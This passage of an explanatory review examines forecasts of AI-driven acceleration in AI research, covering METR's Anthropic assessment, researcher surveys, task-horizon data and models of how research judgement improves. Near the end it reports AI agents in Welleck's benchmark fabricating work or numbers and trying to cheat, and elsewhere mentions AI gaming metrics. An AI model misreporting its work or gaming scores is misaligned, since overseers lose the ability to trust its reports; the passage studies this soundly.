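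The second reply, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), assumes that Anthropic increased experiment compute in proportion to the increase in labour from AI. AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half. This follows roughly from the exponents, because when labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. If a fifth of the acceleration has other causes, as METR guesses, AI labour accounts for 44% of the total, and the factor attributable to AI drops from 1.7 to about 1.4.

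Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it moved chips from other uses to experiments. If it did, one could argue that AI deserves credit for the extra chips too, since it gave the company a reason to use them. The distinction between AI labour and extra chips still matters for a forecast, because a company can move chips to experiments only until the other uses run out. A model that attributes the resulting progress to AI labour will predict that it continues without more chips.

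A gain from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) is another possible cause, and the blogger nostalgebraist has proposed a late gain of this kind. One precedent is a 90% acceleration in the best ECI scores, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies began to concentrate on reinforcement learning. METR's baseline period starts in March 2024, so the pace that Anthropic has now doubled was already nearly twice that of the years before.

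That earlier jump shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace without AI taking over any research. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answers, so it would raise an index of well-specified tasks more than it would improve research taste. If such a gain explains most of the recent acceleration, progress might return to its old pace once companies have exploited it. METR's guess that AI causes most of the current acceleration weighs against this explanation, but its reasons are redacted.

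### What researchers would give up for their AI

Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes researchers as productive as these explanations require. In Greenblatt's model, a sevenfold speedup to each researcher's work is enough to produce an AI-attributable factor of about 1.6. But Tadepalli calculates that a company with such a speedup would rather give up 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than its best AI models.

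The compute figure follows from Greenblatt's formula. Making labour seven times as productive raises software progress 2.9-fold, and a company would have to lose 91% of its experiment compute to cancel that gain. The staff figure is consistent with effective labour growing only as the square root of headcount, because people get in one another's way. Making everyone seven times as fast is then equivalent to having 49 times as many people, so a company could keep one researcher in 49 and progress as fast as before.

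Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and Tadepalli reports that their median answer was to give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Under the same assumptions, either answer implies a speedup of only about 1.3, which would accelerate overall progress by 10% to 12%. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is somewhat larger.

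The difference may arise partly because people remember the tasks where AI helped most. Tadepalli wrote the explainer of METR's assessment in eight hours and would have needed a full working week without AI, a fivefold speedup, but most work did not speed up that much. The wording may also matter, since someone who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim an increase of 1,100%.

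The OpenAI survey also has weaknesses. GPT-5.2 already helped researchers, so the answers measure only the improvement since that model. People may also be bad at judging imaginary trades between staff, chips and software, and OpenAI may get less from its AI than Anthropic does. Still, 1.3 and 12 are so far apart that forecasters who rely on self-reports need to specify which kind they use.

### What the acceleration implies about feedback

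Shorter timelines and a faster takeoff are separate conclusions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws the first with more confidence. Taken at face value, METR's findings mean that AI helps research more than Davidson had realised and that its help is growing faster, so full automation is closer. Whether progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips depends on a loop with three stages:

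higher ECI → more research labour → more total research effort → higher ECI

Davidson finds the first stage much stronger than expected, because AI's contribution to research labour rose a great deal while ECI scores rose by only about two years' worth of earlier progress. The third stage looks a bit stronger too, because some of the recent acceleration seems to have come from progress being easier than before. Someone who doubts that AI supplied the extra labour should raise the estimate for the third stage more, because the faster progress still needs an explanation, unless hiring or experiment compute sped up significantly.

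A shortage of experiments would hold progress back in the second stage, and Davidson changes little here. Progress doubled although training compute grew no faster, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps without extra chips. But a ceiling of several times today's pace, such as the CES function gives for moderate exponents, would not have been noticeable yet. Some improvements may also appear only in larger models, and training compute did keep growing in this period. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several of them.

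Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but is far from inevitable, and is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project. The toy model's forecast in the table, superintelligence in about a year, is conditional on software progress becoming self-sustaining, and Davidson thinks that could go either way.

Tadepalli makes a related point about the step from the SAR to TED-AI. The AI Futures Model treats this step as more AI research, so anything that speeds up AI research brings TED-AI closer. People who expect a long wait usually dispute this because they think AI will need data from other fields, which a company cannot collect just by doing more AI research. METR studied only AI's effect on AI development, so its findings give these people no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds their view plausible but is not sure of it.

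Faster progress on well-specified tasks does not show that the step from automated coding to good research taste is easy, or that the step beyond research is easy.

### Task data from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI does the work their staff give it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these data to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research.

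Naam compares time horizons at 80% success. Converting the best ECI scores of 1 September 2026 into METR's measure gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate for work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes). Some of the difference arises because the strongest model on the ECI is not the one in the internal data. When Naam uses the ECI scores of the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. They rise to more than 110 when Naam compares against the original AI 2027 scenario.

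Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the benchmark extrapolation or AI 2027 predicts, so the difference is widening. Naam attributes the difference to how benchmark tasks are selected. Designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and such tasks are tidier than real work, even in computer science.

Twelve minutes is surprisingly short for models that can complete software projects lasting weeks, and part of the reason may be the 80% requirement. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible, for example because the request is unclear or the data are missing. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, an AI would have to complete 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of them all. The measured horizon would be very short even for an AI that was good at long tasks, and it would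 grow slowly until the AI became extremely reliable. The impossible tasks would affect a 50% horizon much less.

That objection weakens the comparison of levels more than the general point. Unclear requests and missing data are normal in research, and a good researcher notices them and asks a better question. If AI fails on such tasks, it lacks some of the judgement that a SAR would need.

Another possible reply is that Anthropic is far ahead, so data from its rivals cannot contradict METR. Naam had little Anthropic data to work with and criticises the company for not publishing more. Tadepalli notes, however, that Google's latest Gemini models have caught up on public benchmarks, although Google's figures for research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help with research were already decisive, a company with less of it should have fallen behind.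 But Google's unreleased models may still trail, as Tadepalli concedes, and companies can catch up for other reasons, such as using their chips better.

METR and Naam measure different things, and both could be right. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks while AI in everyday research remains unreliable and improves slowly. The model filtered to match METR's figure cannot represent that combination well, because it ties coding ability and research taste to the same growth in effective compute.

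### Tests with no ready-made score

On 20 November, METR published new results on tasks relevant to AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's earlier test suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

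Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The test of evaluation design is especially relevant because designing evaluations is part of AI research, and a poor evaluation can send a team in the wrong direction for months. The results may differ from those on TasteVal, where the best model did better than experts, because the model there had a score to improve, whereas an AI designing an evaluation has to decide what is worth scoring.

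Newsroom America links the weakness to how hard it is to use reinforcement learning when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the trial in which AI agents attempted two conference papers, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Kapoor thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

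## What happens to the dates if hard-to-check judgement improves slowly

The AI Futures Model treats research taste as one skill that improves at one rate. But AI systems have done much better on research tasks with a score than on open-ended ones. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore splits taste into an easily checked part and a hard-to-check part that improves more slowly. In this version of the model, AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027.

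### Transfer and validity

Bodkin built the model with the help of Claude Fable 5.2, starting from the AI Futures Project's November forecast. In it, progress takes three steps. First, researchers run small experiments, and their judgement determines how good the experiments are. The company then tries the best small-scale result at full scale, where some of the gain is usually lost. Transfer is the share that survives. Finally, the gain is measured by a metric, but the company wants a better AI model, which is hard to measure. Validity determines how much of the measured gain is useful in practice.

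If validity is also a share, these definitions amount to:

real gain = small-scale gain × transfer × validity

Suppose a new way of filtering training data improves a small model's score by 10 points. With a transfer of 0.6 and a validity of 0.5, the full-size model's score rises by 6 points, but its users get only 3 points' worth of benefit. Raising transfer to 0.9 would increase the benefit to 4.5 points. After that, better transfer could add very little, because transfer cannot exceed 1. Any large further improvement would have to come from higher validity or better small experiments.

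An AI can practise judging transfer because every large training run gives the company a result to compare with the prediction. These runs are few, but their results are reliable. There is no comparable result for judging validity, so somebody has to notice that an AI has gamed the metric, or wait to see how the new model does in real applications.

In the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's settings, taste improves by 3 human standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Bodkin keeps that rate for transfer but lowers it to 0.5 for validity. The model also divides researchers' time between implementing experiments, judging them and overseeing AI agents. Computing power grows by about 180% a year regardless of what the AIs achieve, which Bodkin considers reasonable over roughly two years. Both dates are based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development.

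### Why the delay is only twenty months

The 0.5 figure is an assumption, and the February 2029 date comes from a single forum post. On the AI Futures Model's scale, 0.5 standard deviations a year means taste doubles roughly every three years. That is much slower than either trend Jaffe and Sherburn found on TasteVal, but their tasks all have scores, so those trends don't show how fast validity improves.

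If AI progress stayed at its 2025 pace, an AI with the median researcher's judgement would need about a year to match the best researcher's if judgement improved at the faster rate, and just over six years at the slower one. Yet the slower rate moves TED-AI only from about 7 months after the post to about 27. Bodkin attributes the fairly short takeoff to compounding gains. While validity lags, AI keeps getting better at the rest of research and the supply of chips keeps growing, so a calendar year can bring as much progress as several years at the 2025 pace. For validity to rise from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's by February 2029, progress would have to average almost three times the 2025 pace.

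The dates depend heavily on the unit. Bodkin's rate is per year of progress, not per calendar year, so AI learns hard-to-check judgement faster whenever research as a whole speeds up. That makes sense if the obstacle is a poor learning algorithm, but much less sense if the AI has to wait to see how its decisions turn out, because faster research doesn't shorten a six-month trial. If validity instead improved by 0.5 standard deviations per calendar year, an AI that had the median researcher's validity in November 2026 would not match the best researcher until early 2033. Bodkin did not run this case, which ignores any help from better algorithms, but it moves the date far more than lowering the rate from 3 to 0.5 does.

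The post gives a date for TED-AI, not for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), so the 20 months are not an estimate of the gap between automated coding and automated research. TED-AI must also match top lawyers, doctors and managers, which requires good judgement in their fields, so some of the delay may come after AI has taken over AI research. February 2029 is also consistent with the AI Futures Project's own forecasts, because Lifland and colleagues are far from certain that TED-AI will arrive before 2028.

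### Reed and Wu on slow feedback

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) applies this to an AI that improves itself inside a data centre. Its benchmark scores would keep rising and it would seem to be approaching superintelligence, but the improvement would not carry over to the outside world.

Reed argues that AIs become good at what they get to practise. For most kinds of work, companies have plenty of writing about the task but no record of anyone doing it. A model that has read a lot of strategy advice for the board game Dominion learns to write advice that looks good, which is a different skill from winning. Learning more efficiently from data does not help if the data do not exist. Reed doubts that companies can simulate the missing data, because the AIs could not tell whether they had succeeded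 at a task they did not yet understand, and some of the information exists only once customers, voters or opponents react. Reed therefore thinks AI has to learn most skills through use in the real economy, in what he calls "serial time".

Coding is Reed's main exception, because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. But Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, so in Bodkin's terms coding has a validity problem too.

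Reed also cites Mechanize, a company that makes training environments. Mechanize says one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed sees this as a sign that training by trial and reward generalises poorly. However, automated coders could make this work very cheap, so the evidence supports a long delay only for failures that nobody has noticed or knows how to score.

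Reed argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce superintelligence in other fields, and gives little reason to think that AI research itself will be hard to automate. The essay therefore supports a long wait between the SAR and TED-AI better than it supports a long gap between automated coding and the SAR.

Cindy Wu's objection applies more directly to AI research. In a post on X, which Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Wu points out that somebody has to define a metric before an AI can improve on it. Wu thinks most of the work of building artificial general intelligence is turning vague aims into measures that a model can pursue without gaming them, and that mistakes are hard to fix later. Choosing such measures is part of a researcher's job, so an AI that learned to do it slowly would take longer to become a SAR.

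### Patel's case for fast feedback

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster, thinks AI research already has enough good measures. A company pretraining a language model can test how well the model predicts unseen text. Patel regards this as the basis of progress in pretraining, not merely a stand-in for it. Other measures don't depend on any particular method. Developers could time how long an AI takes to master an unfamiliar video game, count the open mathematical problems it solves, or see whether an AI trained only on texts up to 1700 can work out general relativity.

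Patel also argues that improvements in learning algorithms tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models are now useful in many other fields. An AI working to improve a narrow score could therefore discover something much more widely useful.

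These are good examples, but they are all successes. To know how far to trust a narrow score, we would need to count the methods that did well on one benchmark and were useless elsewhere. Other researchers also had to use the transformer for years before it was clear how general it was. Predicting unseen text is easy to score, but somebody has to choose the text, which is the kind of decision Wu had in mind.

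In the essay that prompted Wu's objection, Patel compares AI research with mathematics. AI has made the most progress on mathematical problems with definite answers, and has solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics, and value many conjectures mainly for the ideas a proof might lead to, whereas AI companies want a recipe that trains a better model and will use one that nobody fully understands.

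Patel again uses the example of the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas says people could have invented two years earlier. Researchers knew about attention, the transformer's central mechanism, before the 2017 paper. If many advances similarly require only combining existing ideas, a persistent AI with broad knowledge of the literature could find them without especially good taste.

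Patel and Reed agree that better data have driven much of AI's progress. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than architectures did. The data had improved mostly because of better filtering and better ways of making synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in any other subject, so Patel expects automated researchers to be able to do it too. Reed would reply that filtering works only when the useful data have already been collected.

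Both could be right about different milestones. If the main need is better text and better algorithms, a company can make a lot of progress towards a SAR inside its data centre. Skills that are poorly recorded in text could still take much longer. Bodkin cites Patel's argument to support fast improvement in transfer and Wu's to support slow improvement in validity, but neither argument includes a numerical estimate.

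### What agents do with and without a score

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 show how much it helps AI agents to have a score to improve. In *REE*, Xuan (2026) gave agents 100 research problems from 23 scientific domains, each with a working solution that they had up to 12 hours to improve. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%, and on average both overtook the expert solution within two hours. Their best solutions mostly adapted or combined known methods, much as Patel would expect.

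*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) instead gave nine agents a published paper and a direction for further research, and asked them to write a follow-up. Scientists at American national laboratories supplied the directions from their own unpublished work, along with conditions that a good paper would have to meet. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its records.

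The two tests differ in more than whether the agent has a score. Writing an honest and complete paper takes a different skill from improving a solution, and meeting every condition is a strict standard. People chose the problem in both tests, so neither shows whether an agent can find a good one. Still, it would be hard to predict the second result from the first.

Kirgis and colleagues' trial, part of a project called CRUX, is closer to the work of an AI company. A Nature Portfolio article, which the Chinese site Huxiu republished as *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), describes the two tasks on which their agents scored so poorly. One was to find a way to precisely control a chatbot's personality, and the other was to design a fault detector for a type of neural network.

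The system ran hundreds of experiments within days, caught its own fabrications and did not try to cheat, unlike most of the agents in Welleck's test. But as disappointing results came in, it kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little. In Bodkin's terms, this is mainly a failure of validity, because the system kept producing results without recognising that they were no longer worth having.

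Huxiu reports that some experts thought the system had too few guardrails and that tighter control would have helped. If they are right, part of what looks like slowly improving judgement is an engineering problem that automated coders would be good at solving. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on the trial, thinks full automation of open-ended research is still a long way off.

People could try to supply the missing score by rating research decisions for an AI to learn from. Baig and colleagues' test of judgement about AI safety proposals shows how hard this is. They had experienced researchers discuss their disagreements before giving final ratings, and kept only the comparisons the researchers felt strongly confident about. That left 92 pairs of proposals, and Baig and colleagues expect some disagreement even on those. An AI could still learn something from such ratings, but they are expensive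 and noisy, and they record what researchers expect to be valuable rather than what later proves to be.

The forecasts depend on how fast AI's judgement improves, but all these tests measure it at a single moment. AI could score low today and still be improving quickly. Repeating the same open-ended tests with successive models would measure the rate of improvement, and that measurement could then replace Bodkin's 0.5.

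### If AI research needs a new training method

AI 2027 has no separate rate for judgement, but in its scientific case, which has a 30% probability, present training methods can't teach AI what it lacks. With the figures that Kokotajlo and Lifland use, about five human-only years and multipliers rising from 5 to 25, this case takes:

5 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 ≈ 0.5 years

The calculations that follow are not Kokotajlo and Lifland's. They ask what happens if a superhuman coder speeds up work on this particular problem much less than it speeds up AI research in general. Suppose half of the five years consists of waiting to learn whether an AI trained by a new method makes good decisions. Coders cannot shorten the wait, so even if they made everything else instantaneous, the work would go only twice as fast:

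5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 years

This also assumes that the multiplier stays at 2 until somebody solves the problem. That is reasonable if AI's judgement cannot improve without the missing method, but too pessimistic if partial solutions raise the multiplier before then. The table shows calendar years for the middle and both ends of Kokotajlo and Lifland's range.

| Speedup on the problem | 2 human-only years | 5 human-only years | 15 human-only years |
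|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 5 to 25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Rises from 2 to 25 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Rises from 2 to 5 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Stays at 2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

A company could shorten the wait by testing many candidate methods at once, if it had enough chips. It might also find quick tests that predict which methods will lead to good judgement later. Either would move the answer towards the top of the table.

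If the speedup stays at 2 in AI 2027's scientific case and nothing changes in the others, the median gap in the overall forecast rises only from 0.3 years to about 0.4, while the 90th percentile rises from about one year to about three and a half. The median hardly moves because the slow feedback affects only a case with a 30% chance. That is still enough to make a gap of several years a serious possibility, which a comparison of medians alone would miss.

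### Which assumptions move which date

The next table shows how results from the models discussed so far change when one assumption is varied at a time. A dagger marks results calculated from a model's inputs; forecasters reported the others. The gaps don't all start and end at the same milestones, so the size of a change within a row is more informative than a comparison between rows.

| Model | Assumption changed | Size of change | Effect on the coding date | Effect on the gap |
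|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Effective compute needed for full automation | 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP | Earlier; full automation moves from 2043 to 2034 | 4.3 to 3.7 years, for 20% to 100% of research tasks |
| Full Takeoff Model | Coding's share of research | Half to four-fifths | 3 years later, without AI help† | 5 to 2 years, without AI help† |
| AI 2027 | Human-only time | 4 to 10 years | None | 0.4 to 1 year† |
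| AI 2027 | Initial speedup from the superhuman coder | 5 to 2.5 times | None | 0.4 to 0.6 years† |
| AI 2027, scientific case | Speedup on the missing method | 5 rising to 25, to a constant 2 | None | 0.5 to 2.5 years† |
| CES function, with four human-only years | Ceiling set by experiment compute | 32 to 2 times | Not modelled | Minimum rises from 6.5 weeks to 2 years† |
| AI Futures Model | Growth pattern of time horizons | Across METR's range | 2028 to 2049 | Longer after a late AC, as chip growth slows |
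| AI Futures Model | Rate at which taste improves | 2.1 to 3 standard deviations a year | Small | 18 to 12 months at the 2025 pace† |
| AI Futures Model | Taste when coding is automated | One standard deviation below the median to one above | Small | 23 to 12 months at the 2025 pace† |
| Kwa's model | Coding's share of research | 90% to 50% | Earlier | 2.7 to 5 years, without further automation† |
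| Bodkin's model | Rate at which validity improves | 3 to 0.5 standard deviations a year | Depends on how much judgement coding needs | TED-AI 20 months later, perhaps partly after the SAR |

The coding date depends most on how capable forecasters think an automated coder (AC) must be and how soon they expect AI to get there. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the horizon that an AC needs. Along with new data, these changes moved the median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028. They included no new evidence about research taste. Lifland and colleagues later preferred coding uplift, which is also evidence about coding.

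The gap depends on how good AI's judgement is when it takes over coding, how fast that judgement improves, and how large the speedup from automated coding is.

Slower overall progress delays the coding date and lengthens the gap. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the stretch from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029, about one and a half times as long. They later raised their estimate to about 75% based on more data.

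Slowly improving judgement can also delay the AC and shorten the gap that follows, if replacing a company's programmers requires an AI to recognise code that passes its tests but that a maintainer would reject.

In the AI Futures Model, a later AC does not automatically shorten the gap, so a user who delays the AC also has to raise its starting taste. If taste improves by 2.1 standard deviations a year, an AC that arrives six months later at the 2025 pace should start with taste about one standard deviation higher. The SAR's date then stays the same, and the gap shrinks by six months.
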